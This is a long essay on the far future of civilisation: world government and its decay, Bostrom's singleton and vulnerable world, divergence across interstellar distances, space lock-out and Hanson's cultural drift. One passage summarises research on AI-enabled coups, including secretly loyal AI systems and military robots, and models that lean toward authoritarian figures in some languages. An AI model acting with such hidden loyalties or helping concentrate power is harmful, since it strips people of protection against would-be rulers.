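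Hanson doubts that a world government would stay healthy even without rivals. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he collects examples of large systems that decay. As programmers add features to software, its parts come to depend on each other in so many ways that every change becomes hard, and they usually end up rewriting it from scratch. Laws become tangled too, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which he reads as showing that premodern states decayed with age. Competitive industries and whole biospheres, however, keep improving even though the firms and organisms in them die. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like these or like the systems that decay.

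Hanson's examples are better evidence that large systems become rigid than that they collapse. He notes that the death rate of firms does not seem to depend on their age. Old software can keep running for years after it has become too expensive to improve, until someone replaces it. A world government with nobody to replace it could become rigid and incompetent yet remain in power.

Finnveden and colleagues reply to the historical cases by listing why past regimes fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Other regimes fell because soldiers joined coups or refused to stop them. A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and loyal AIs would not join a coup. This answers the example of empires well, but the example of software less well, because AI systems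 are software. Software decays through piecemeal changes. An institution could avoid such changes by forbidding most change, but then it would stagnate.

If entrenched governments sometimes collapse, the argument from long periods of time leads to a different future. Suppose a free society has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society has a 0.01% chance each year of escaping. Civilisation would then spend about 91% of its time under an entrenched order. But each order would last 10,000 years on average, and a million years would contain about 90 of them. Such a history might include a great deal of variety over its whole length, even though there would be little at any one time.

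In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson adds that immortality doesn't produce stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and yet their values often change. He thinks permanent control would require one AI to overtake the rest of the world very suddenly, which he considers unlikely. He also expects any ruler of Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers the takeover point, since treaties and strong defences could preserve an existing division of power without a single ruler.

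### Why someone might want central control

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives reasons to want a singleton, which could defeat any threat to its position and control matters such as taxation and territory. It could prevent the wasteful races and the loss of valuable traits that competition might otherwise cause. It could be a government, but it could also be a moral code that required its followers to favour one another and spread until obeying it was in everyone's interest. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

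Bostrom gives a more urgent reason for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to make, but physicists didn't know that in advance. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

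Bostrom calls the present state of the world the *semi-anarchic default condition*. States can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing crimes, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

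Variety of motives is part of the danger. If one person in a million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people, and the threat of punishment won't deter someone who wants to die. Bostrom's solution is preventive policing. In its extreme form, everyone would have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and software would look for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Having a human-level AI watch each person, as Finnveden and colleagues imagine, would have cost about $88,000 per person a year at their 2022 price for renting the chips. They cite past falls in computing prices by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to $140 in roughly 11 to 36 years.

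Policing individuals would not stop governments from attacking each other. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, ordinary leaders would be tempted to use it, and tighter control at home might only make them more dangerous. Bostrom thinks preventing this requires global governance. Neither policing nor global governance would reliably help against an experiment whose danger nobody foresaw, because a united world might run it too.

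He gives no overall verdict on a singleton, but he describes its drawbacks. People under constant observation may become cautious and conventional. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and their success can inspire reform, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to make any of this possible.

How much these losses matter depends on how far the damage from one failure spreads. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of turning disastrously bad. If the world has ten independent governments and each can harm only its own people, the chance that all ten turn bad is one in 10 billion, compared with 10% for a single world government. If any one of them can destroy everyone, the chance of disaster is 65% with ten governments and still 10% with one. Bostrom's case for central control is strong only if technology makes it realistic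 for one government to destroy everyone, and if a world government would be no more likely to turn bad than an ordinary state.

### Who would be in control

Recent work on AI and concentrated power gives reasons to doubt that last condition. MacAskill expects would-be dictators to be more sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative than average. A dictator also never has to listen to opposing arguments.

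Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a very small group could take over even an established democracy. Coups have always needed human supporters, who could refuse to help. Leaders could replace these supporters with AI systems that obey only the leaders, or the head of an AI project could build systems, such as military robots, that are secretly loyal to that person. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that power could also become concentrated gradually, without a deliberate coup.

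The first AGI project might become a world government without planning to, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeyed. If the AGI quickly led to much more capable systems, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other states and prevent anyone from catching up. This depends on progress being very fast and staying within one project, and the note treats both conditions as uncertain. A private company would probably not get that far, because its government could take it over first.

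*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets the threshold for extreme concentration at lasting and severe disempowerment of most people in the world. Stead and Hobbs (2026) divide extreme concentration into acquiring power, disempowering others and entrenching the result, according to *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much language models help users who want to shift power. By refusing such requests, AI systems could replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers once gave. But an AI that enforced a constitution for a million years would need steadier judgement than Piedrahita and colleagues (2026) found in eight current models, which generally favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when users wrote in Mandarin, as cited in *PowerBench*.

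### Locking in variety

A lasting central authority could protect differences instead of making everyone alike. For example, two rival countries could bind themselves to a compromise by signing a treaty and building all their military and police AIs to enforce it. Each country would have to inspect the other's AIs well enough to confirm this, so the plan depends on progress in understanding how AI systems work.

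Ten cultures could use the same method to guarantee each other's territory by treaty. Without the treaty, a culture that grew 1% a year faster than the rest could take over within about a thousand years. Under the treaty, it could fill only its own land, so the effective number of cultures by territory would stay at ten. Finnveden and colleagues think the best institutions might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies as insurance against its own mistakes.

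A treaty of this kind protects variety between its members but not within them. One member could impose a single creed on its people and forbid them to leave. The treaty would also favour the groups that existed when it was signed, unless it gave new ones a way to form.

*AGI and World Government* shows how hard it is to write fair rules for such an arrangement. It tentatively recommends that a coalition of democracies should control the first AGI project under a temporary agreement, with each country holding a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens, but fixed shares become unfair as populations change. If two countries start with equal populations and votes, and one's population grows 2% a year faster, after a century each of its citizens has about a seventh as much voting power as a citizen of the other.

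Hanson thinks that any authority strong enough to limit competition and protect debate might itself freeze values. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries more about a world government that works well than about one that decays. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to choose policies, and he thinks it could make a world government competent enough to last. If that government's goal were to survive as long as possible and keep its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

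## The view that distance will split civilisation into many kinds

A central authority would find it hard to govern across space because no order can travel faster than light. If it sent an instruction to a settlement 1,000 light years away, it would wait at least 2,000 years to learn whether the settlers had obeyed. By then they might have a language and laws that nobody at the centre had foreseen. Some people therefore expect civilisation to become more varied as it spreads, and a proposed law of biology gives them another reason.

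### Why separate things grow apart

In *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law* (2010), the opening chapter of *Biology's First Law*, the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon describe a new picket fence whose pickets are all identical. Pollen stains one picket, a passing animal chips the paint on another, and the foot of a third goes mouldy. The pickets become less and less alike, though nothing is pushing them to differ. McShea and Brandon propose that diversity and complexity likewise tend to increase in any evolving system with variation and heredity. Selection and other constraints can strengthen this tendency, block it or overwhelm it, but it is always there. McShea and Brandon define a thing's complexity as the diversity of its parts, regardless of what those parts do.

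Brandon and McShea, in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory*, illustrate this with ten teeth in a reptile's jaw that all start at 20 mm long. At every step, each tooth grows or shrinks by 1 mm with equal probability. The expected variance in length equals the number of steps, so the typical distance from the starting length is about 5.5 mm after 30 steps and 10 mm after 100. If teeth under 15 mm can't pierce an important food and the jaw has no room for teeth over 25 mm, the spread stops growing, but it would start growing again if either limit were removed. Brandon and McShea see the same process in languages that descend from a common parent.

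The law is less secure within a single population. Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, imagine a thousand populations that each carry two versions of a gene in equal numbers, with no selection and no mutation. Chance alone eventually leaves every population with only one version, and about half the populations end up with each version. The effective number of versions within a population falls from 2 to 1, while the effective number between populations rises from 1 to 2. McShea and Brandon reply that the lack of mutation is a constraint, but Barrett and colleagues show that variation within a population would usually fall even with a little mutation. Isolated settlements might follow the same pattern, each becoming more uniform internally and more different from the others.

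Societies that start out very different could also become more alike without any contact, if only a limited range of ways of life is workable. Suppose one population averages just over 3 feet tall and another just under 7, and each gets a new ideal height at random between 3 and 7 feet. Their heights will almost certainly move closer together, with the expected gap falling from nearly 4 feet to about 16 inches.

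Biologists generally still believe that complexity has risen over the history of life, according to *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*. McShea himself, in *Complexity*, considers an overall trend mostly undemonstrated, because many lineages have become simpler. He finds it more puzzling that mammals have only about 250 types of cell, when each of their billions of cells could in principle be unique. He argues that selection keeps cells uniform wherever the body needs them to be. A future civilisation could have similar reasons to keep its parts alike, and the law does not indicate how strong those reasons would be.

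### One best design or many local ones

Hanson discussed the law and asked whether diversity will keep growing, or at least not shrink much, into the distant future. He weighed three considerations and left the question open.

One reason to expect less variety is that physics is the same everywhere. If there is a single best way to arrange atoms for each purpose, then within a million years people should have found the most competitive designs, and everyone would use them. However, a galaxy could take a long time to become uniform. Suppose that inventors at the centre of the Milky Way released a better design every 100 years, and that everyone adopted it as soon as the news arrived. Settlements 50,000 light years out would be 500 versions behind, so about 500 versions would be in use at once. The number would start to fall only after inventors had found the last improvement, and it would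 reach one 50,000 years later.

Hanson's second consideration is that the best design for one thing depends on other choices nearby, some of them made long ago and too hard to change. Countries still drive on different sides of the road, for example, though neither side is better. Twenty independent choices of this kind allow more than a million combinations, all equally good. Space contains far more places than Earth does, with weaker links between them, so many such legacies could survive. But a million societies that differed only in their equivalents of road rules would count as many kinds while having very low disparity.

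The last consideration is that a stable central power might form before settlers disperse and meet no aliens strong enough to matter. It might reduce diversity to protect itself, or it might like diversity and create more. Which it does depends on what its rulers want, not on physics.

### How far light delay separates people

Language gives a rough measure of how fast cultures change. Most English speakers can't read the English of a thousand years ago without training. The table shows how many times two places could exchange a question and an answer in a thousand years.

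| Route | One-way time for a signal | Exchanges in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | more than 10 million |
| Earth to Neptune | about 4 hours | about 1 million |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | about 118 |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | none |

Travel is slower still. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach the nearest star and a million years to cross the galaxy, more than three times as long as our species has existed.

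These delays are unavoidable, but their effect on culture depends on whether the settlers listen to each other. Suppose the culture of a capital takes one random step each year, like the teeth in Brandon and McShea's model, and a colony copies each step as soon as it hears of it. A colony *D* light years away would typically differ from the capital by √*D* steps, which is about 2 steps at the nearest star and about 316 on the far side of the galaxy. Two cultures that changed independently for 1,000 years would typically differ by about 45 steps, even if they were neighbours. Among nearby stars, the decision to keep in touch therefore matters much more than the delay. Across the galaxy, the delay alone produces large differences, but only while the capital keeps changing, because every colony would eventually match a capital that stopped.

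Short distances could feel long to minds that ran on computers. If they thought 1,000 times faster than people do, a signal to Mars would seem to take between 2 and 15 days, and a signal to Neptune nearly six months. A civilisation of such minds could start to split without leaving the solar system.

### Where contact ends for good

Inside a galaxy, signals are slow but they do arrive. Between distant galaxies they eventually won't, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If it settles into steady exponential growth, as the standard cosmological model predicts, a signal can reach only those galaxies that are within about 17 billion light years when someone sends it. A galaxy that is now *d* billion light years away will pass this limit after roughly

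*t* = 17 ln(17 / *d*) billion years.

The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 54 million light years away, so *d* = 0.054 and the formula gives about 98 billion years. Scientific American's *The End of Cosmology?* gives a similar figure, citing work by the astronomers Abraham Loeb and Kentaro Nagamine. They found that the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small companions) will merge into one huge collection of stars, and that all other galaxies will be out of reach in about 100 billion years. The most distant galaxies move out of reach first. Loeb explained in the Harvard Gazette (2001) that some already have, although light they gave off earlier is still reaching us.

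If people had settled many groups of galaxies by then, their descendants in different groups could never again trade, fight or argue with one another, and no government could rule them all. This conclusion rests almost entirely on physics. It would fail only if the acceleration of the universe's expansion weakened enough, which cosmologists can't rule out. But isolation only removes outside influence, so two groups whose founders had fixed the same values in place could remain alike forever.

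### Holding a star system

Long before then, conquest could erase the differences between settlements close enough to reach each other. Whether it would depends on defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. MacAskill points out in an essay for Forethought that past periods of defence dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. If defenders of star systems still had the advantage once every major technology existed, no new weapon could take it away.

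Distance does help defenders somewhat. Suppose an attacker 100 light years away launches missiles at half the speed of light. The attacker sees the defences as they were 100 years earlier, and the missiles take 200 years to arrive, so they meet defences 300 years newer than the ones the attacker saw. The attacker then waits another 100 years to learn whether the attack worked. Meanwhile, survivors can rebuild with local energy and materials, but the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.

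A laser is more dangerous, because nobody can see the beam before it strikes. A new settlement that hadn't yet built defences might be easy to destroy, even if an older one would be almost impossible to capture. The delays in these examples follow from physics, but the claim that defence would take far fewer resources than attack is a guess about weapons that nobody has built.

If the guess is right, how people first divide up the stars could decide who holds them from then on. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get the most, and an auction would favour the richest. Trade and gifts could change the shares later, but only if the owners agreed.

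Defence dominance would preserve the original mixture of cultures, as a treaty guaranteeing each culture's territory would, however unequally that territory was divided. But defences against ships and missiles would not stop a persuasive enough message from converting a distant population, and each population could also change by itself.

### Locking rivals out of space

The most unequal start would be for a single country to reach space first and stop everyone else from following. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, which Forethought released in October, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate what this would cost. They expect industry in space to eventually outgrow industry on Earth, where waste heat limits growth, so a country that kept space to itself might in time dominate everyone else.

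A leader could fill the most useful orbits with data centres and claim the best sites on the Moon without using force. Stone and his co-authors call this *soft lock-out*. They estimate that it would add $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7%, to the roughly $1 trillion a rival would have to spend on a comparable presence in space. That increase is too small to keep out a determined country.

*Hard lock-out* means destroying rivals' rockets as they take off, using space-based interceptors. At current launch and hardware costs, a system covering today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford that, and is already pursuing a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defence. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets in quick succession, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. Forethought's podcast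 episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) adds jamming, hacking and strikes on launch sites. Parrack thinks the United States will build the capability but hold back from using it, although SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity.

Stone and colleagues put the chance that hard lock-out leads to complete domination at about 5%. They give 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still recover from, and 10% to a balance of power in space that reflects the one on Earth. Nobody seems to have previously estimated what such a lock-out would require, and the percentages are judgements about how rivals would behave. If the percentages are right, several powers will probably reach space, unless one has come to dominate Earth first. But under finders keepers, even a recoverable lead could be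 enough to claim most of the nearby stars.

### Sending the same values everywhere

Separate settlements diverge only if they change, and their founders might be able to prevent that. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) discusses whether self-reproducing probes would gradually mutate and stop following their designers' instructions. It treats mutation as a technological problem with no fundamental barrier to a solution. The digital error correction that could protect a stored mind for a billion years would also work on a probe. McShea and Brandon's law would then not apply, because it requires heritable variation.

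The founders could also act very quickly. Forethought's essay estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If one group controlled the launch, it could give every craft the same values before distance separated them.

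Physics seems to allow this, but that doesn't mean anyone would want it. Several groups might launch their own probes, or a single group might send a variety. The probes' values might also change as they learned about places their designers hadn't foreseen.

### Civilisations that stay at home

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions whether advanced civilisations will spread out at all. He contrasts two deliberately simple models. An "empire-state" expands from star to star almost without limit. A "city-state" stays in its home system, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on using its resources more efficiently. Past a certain size, signal delays, noise and limited bandwidth would make a city-state less efficient, giving it a reason to stop growing. Its members could still study the galaxy with telescopes and small probes.

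If our descendants lived like this, signals would cross most of their territory in hours. They could keep copying and correcting each other, and distance would separate them only from aliens.

Ćirković's main argument is that if human expansion is explained by evolved drives to reproduce and fill every available niche, as many people think, those drives should lose their force once minds no longer depend on biology. But digital minds can be copied, and those that want more copies of themselves will tend to become more numerous, as Hanson argued about emulated people. Selection could therefore restore the drive to expand, unless the civilisation controlled copying. Ćirković thinks other mechanisms of change might replace natural selection, but admits that very little is known about how such minds would evolve.

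His point about energy is firmer, at least for massive stars. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy. Massive stars leave behind a neutron star or a black hole, and matter falling towards one of these can release roughly ten times as much energy as it would through fusion. A civilisation that could tap this energy would not have to leave when its star burned out. The Sun will leave a white dwarf, whose gravity offers much less energy than fusion does, so our descendants would gain little. Some civilisations could therefore stay or leave, but we can't tell from the physics which of them would choose to go.

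Ćirković also gives reasons to choose against it. He reads the history of Spain and Portugal as evidence that empires cost more than they bring in. He adds that settlers would damage any alien life they found, and that a fleet built for conquest could be turned against the civilisation's own citizens. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum similarly suggest, according to *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), that rapid expansion may be unsustainable, leaving compact societies that spread very slowly if at all.

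Astronomers have seen no galaxy that a civilisation has visibly rebuilt. The typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so if civilisations are common, many have had plenty of time to expand. Ćirković takes the lack of visible empires as weak support for the city-state model and says it isn't conclusive alone. Astronomers would also see no empires if civilisations were extremely rare.

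His argument also has to hold for almost every civilisation. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* accepts that most advanced species might turn inward, and requires expansion to be rare to fit what astronomers see. But the few that do expand would end up with nearly all the resources. If 999 civilisations kept to one star each and another settled a billion, it would hold 99.9999% of the inhabited systems. Ćirković mentions that efficient city-states might prevent this by banding together to contain a would-be empire. They would have to notice it early and agree to act, across the same distances that make a galaxy hard to govern.

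## The view that many separate cultures should keep competing

Hanson argues that a civilisation stays healthy only if it contains many separate cultures that compete, and that ours has lost most of them in the past three centuries. Distance won't separate human cultures until people leave Earth, which he thinks is too long to wait. Bostrom feared that competition would eliminate things people value, but Hanson thinks they could also disappear because cultures have stopped competing.

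### Four conditions that have changed since 1700

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson attributes humanity's success to cultural evolution, in which people copy each other's behaviour and natural selection acts on what they copy. He calls a culture adaptive if it tends to grow and leave descendants. Any single culture can change for the worse, but this does little lasting harm if healthier neighbours replace it. Hanson compares the process to driving a car, which stays on the road only if its speed, its steering and the driver's view are good enough for the bends ahead. He names four such conditions for cultures and thinks all four have worsened.

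| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, dominated by one world elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often ended failing cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility take centuries to act |
| Change in surroundings | World population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
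| Change within cultures | People tried to keep to the old ways | People admire activists who change norms |

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes how cultural variety fell. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the French state forced many separate peasant communities to adopt one language and one set of measures. Over the past century, elites everywhere have come to resemble each other, so an ambitious young person from any country can fit into any international organisation. Young people now drive much cultural change, but Hanson sees no sign that they choose their causes by asking what will help a society last.

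How much the loss of variety matters depends on how rare it is for a culture to suit new conditions. If one culture in 100 does, a world with 200 independent cultures has an 87% chance of including at least one, and a world with ten has a chance of just under 10%. If only one in 10,000 does, even 200 cultures have a 2% chance, while 100,000 are almost certain to include one. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

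### Norms that nobody can change alone

Hanson claims that cultural evolution has failed, even though technology and business practices are improving at record rates. He says these still improve because individuals can vary them by themselves. A firm can try a new machine without its neighbours' permission, and others can copy it if it works. But conformity makes a whole society keep other norms, such as when people marry, how long they study and what the law forbids. One of his examples is paying organ donors, which only Iran allows, so hardly anyone can find out whether it works better.

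Hanson compares such norms to the features that define a species. Animals of one species can differ in many ways, but they have to share certain features to mate. Those features can't evolve through competition within the species, only through some species flourishing while others die out. Hanson says more of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, than from those in large open ones. Species with small populations innovate more slowly, but there are more of them. He sees the same pattern in business, where industries with many small firms innovate more overall than those with a few large ones.

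These comparisons support the idea that variety between groups matters, but they don't show how much. When Ivan, the interviewer, asked about the size of the biological effect, Hanson said only that it was substantial and that he would have to return to the papers. Cultures also borrow from each other more freely than species do. Ivan pointed out that a company's finance department may have more in common with other finance departments than with the engineers down the corridor. Hanson accepts that each behaviour has its own scale, and worries most about those that people can change only across a nation or the whole world. (Experiments on divided populations test the general idea more directly.)

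Hanson's *High-Dimensional Foraging* offers another analogy, in which creatures look for food in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They can't see far, and food grows back slowly if at all, so a creature that searches alone will probably starve. But in such a space, a short rope can join creatures that are searching very different regions. Those that find nothing can pull themselves along a rope to a place with plenty of food, and those with plenty can reward others for scouting.

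There are also far more possible ways of organising a society than anyone could survey. Hanson therefore wants subcultures that differ greatly but still talk to each other, so that people can move to the ones that succeed. If everybody joins a single culture, they will have few alternatives when it fails, even if it was the best one available when they joined. But the links that let people leave a failing culture also expose every culture to the dominant one, and the groups that have best resisted it have few links to anyone else.

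### Whether there is really only one culture

Ivan objected that present societies still contain deep differences. Religious and conservative people, for instance, tend to have more children. Hanson replied that there might be ten cultures rather than one, but that this is still far fewer than hundreds of thousands. He dismissed much of the variety that people celebrate today, such as food, clothing and holidays, because it hardly affects which groups grow. Fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* like different things but live in much the same way. The difference would start to matter if the fans of one series all decided not to have children.

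The same test applies to his count for 1700. Neighbouring villages often shared a religion, a language and rules about marriage. If 200,000 villages belonged to 500 regions, and norms differed only between regions, there were 500 cultures for this purpose, and the fall to ten is by a factor of 50 rather than 20,000. Variety has probably declined a great deal on either count, but the enormous figures come partly from counting every village as a separate culture.

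Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that some societies remain more culturally diverse than others, although shared surroundings and norms have made people more alike. They trace part of the difference to the diversity of prehistoric populations. Some of their measures come from folklore and music, which Hanson would consider shallow, but they also measure how much people differ in norms and values. In their theory, a culture can change without dying in two ways: parents can pass on traits that suit new conditions, and people can adopt traits from other groups. If both work well, the end of famine and conquest has removed only part of what keeps cultures adaptive.

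### Drift, or something pushing

Hanson's main evidence that culture has gone wrong is the fall in fertility. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself for the first time. Norms that plausibly contribute include later marriage, longer schooling and more intensive parenting.

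In biology, drift means random change without selection. Random change should raise fertility in some places and lower it in others, but fertility has fallen across most of the world. A critic writing in *The demographic transition revisited* (2024) therefore calls drift "a sideshow". On this view, ideas and habits compete with genes for people's time and energy. People once learned mostly from their families, so ideas that left their holders childless tended to die out. People now learn mostly from strangers, so an idea can spread widely even if its holders have no children.

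Hanson's definition of drift is broader than the biological one because it includes predictable changes that follow when selection weakens, as well as random wandering. For example, he suggests that farming societies needed discipline, religion and large families, and that rich people are now returning to habits more like those of foragers. He told Ivan that the term was tentative, and the title of a September 2026 post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", conveys his meaning better than the biological definition does. His argument would hold under another name, but the cause of these changes matters because it affects which remedies would work.

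Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, gives an economic explanation for falling fertility. He and Patrick Norrick estimate that it is falling because modern life makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. The decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. This explanation doesn't require a single world culture, since separate cultures could respond to the same economic pressures in the same way. But the Amish, a Christian group in North America, and the Haredim, strictly observant Jews, still have large families in rich countries. Culture can evidently outweigh these pressures, although the Amish also avoid some of them by limiting technology.

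Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, agrees with Hanson that societies are losing variety they will need, but blames too much selection rather than too little. Competitors pursue measurable stand-ins for their real goals, and selection favours those who do so most efficiently. An academic might chase citations rather than understanding. If Tan is right, stronger competition could make matters worse unless it rewarded something closer to the real goal. Selection may well be weak on whole cultures and strong on the people and firms inside them, in which case both accounts are partly true.

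### From falling fertility to a new civilisation

Hanson expects something like the fall of the Roman Empire. Population would peak and decline, followed by the economy and then the rate of innovation. He thinks societies became liberal partly because liberal ones were winning, so they would become less liberal once there was no more innovation to gain. Small religious groups with many children would eventually take over. They would grow rich, form a new monoculture and decline too.

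The link between population and innovation comes from economic models of growth. In a simple version, knowledge grows at a rate *g* that is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a fraction *η* each year, the growth rate shrinks with it, and total future growth adds up to

*g*/*η*

which equals 1/*η* years of progress at the original rate. A population that falls 1% a year therefore has 100 years' worth left, however long it survives. With *g* at 2%, knowledge would grow about 7.4-fold and then level off. A 2% decline leaves only 50 years' worth. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson puts the remaining progress at a little over half a century's worth.

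Ivan considers this the weakest part of the argument. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that its results "are not a forecast". Britain began the Industrial Revolution with a relatively small population, so population size can't explain everything. Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The model also counts only human researchers. Hanson accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, an exception that matters more as AI systems take on research.

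His forecast about religious groups rests on arithmetic. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their number has doubled every 20 years for more than a century. At that rate they would reach 8 billion in about 286 years. If the rest of humanity, also about 8 billion, started shrinking now by a third every 30 years, the two groups would each have roughly 500 million people in about 206 years. In practice the crossover would come later, because the UN projects that world population will keep growing until around 2080.

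The projection depends heavily on how many children stay Amish. With 25 years to a generation, doubling every 20 years makes each generation about 2.4 times as large as the last. If an extra 30% of children left, doubling would take about 34 years and the crossover would come after about 290 years. If an extra 58% left, the Amish would stop growing. Hanson cites early Christianity as a precedent and says it also doubled every 20 years for three centuries, but Christianity gained many converts. The Amish could also change as they grew. Ivan observes that, by some counts, a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, who were once an insular and fertile group too.

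Some critics ask why the outcome would be a disaster, even if the forecast is right. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that healthy selection should replace a culture with a more adaptive one. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that its successor would discard. By his reasoning, Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to stop Christians from replacing it. He particularly fears losing open intellectual inquiry. This gives members of the present culture a good reason to worry, but the reason comes from their values rather than from the theory of selection. Restoring selection would therefore be a poor remedy if it also eliminated open inquiry.

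### Restoring selection without mass death

Hanson's *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists eight ways to improve the four conditions. Poverty or war could return to premodern levels. The world could split into dozens of insular cultures that traded but had little other contact. Markets could take over choices about marriage, children and law. Competition could drive AIs' wages down to subsistence while the AIs evolved their own cultures. Technology could change more slowly, people could come to despise cultural activists, or societies could bring back the norms of successful cultures from before 1700.

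People who answered his polls ranked markets and a divided world highest overall, and AI competition last. They liked the idea of restoring old norms and of shaming activists, but thought both almost impossible. They disliked the idea of war returning, but thought it fairly likely. Polls like these measure how attractive or plausible people find an option, but don't show whether it would work.

Hanson admits that the remedies have serious drawbacks. Dividing the world would greatly slow innovation and be hard to enforce. Ivan adds that children leave small communities for the monoculture unless the communities are very insular, and most people distrust very insular communities. More poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm. If 8 billion people lived in 100 cultures of equal size and five failed each generation, 400 million people in each generation would live through a collapse. Some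 might join a neighbouring culture, but in 1700 failure often meant hunger or conquest.

Selection can work without killing people. In the foraging analogy, people move to a better place. They can also learn from trials, as farmers can test a new crop on one field before depending on it. Trials work less well for norms about marriage or children, whose effects may take generations to appear. People may also copy whatever has high status rather than whatever lasts. In "Directed Culture Trials", posted in October 2026, Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. So he no longer treats the conditions of 1700 as something to restore.

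Leaving more choices to markets would avoid mass death, but one objection is that investors ignore the distant future. Hanson blames a nineteenth-century British court ruling, which he says stopped people from creating foundations that simply reinvest their money. Such foundations would grow until they pushed interest rates down. At 5% interest, a benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $58 today, while at 2% it is worth about $19,000. Low rates would make investors care more about the future, though only about benefits that someone could eventually sell. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson calls greater reliance on markets a long shot.

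Hanson's preferred solution, in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, is for a large political community to adopt futarchy, in which betting markets choose policies to serve the community's goals. About 30% of the weight might go to a distant goal that people would treat as sacred, such as hastening the day when a million people live in space, and the rest to peace, income and leisure. A declining civilisation would probably never reach the distant goal, so the markets would favour policies that prevented decline. This approach replaces much of the competition between cultures with deliberate steering. If one government adopted it for the whole world, that government might also block every rival, a risk Hanson himself sees in a competent world government.

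### AIs with cultures of their own

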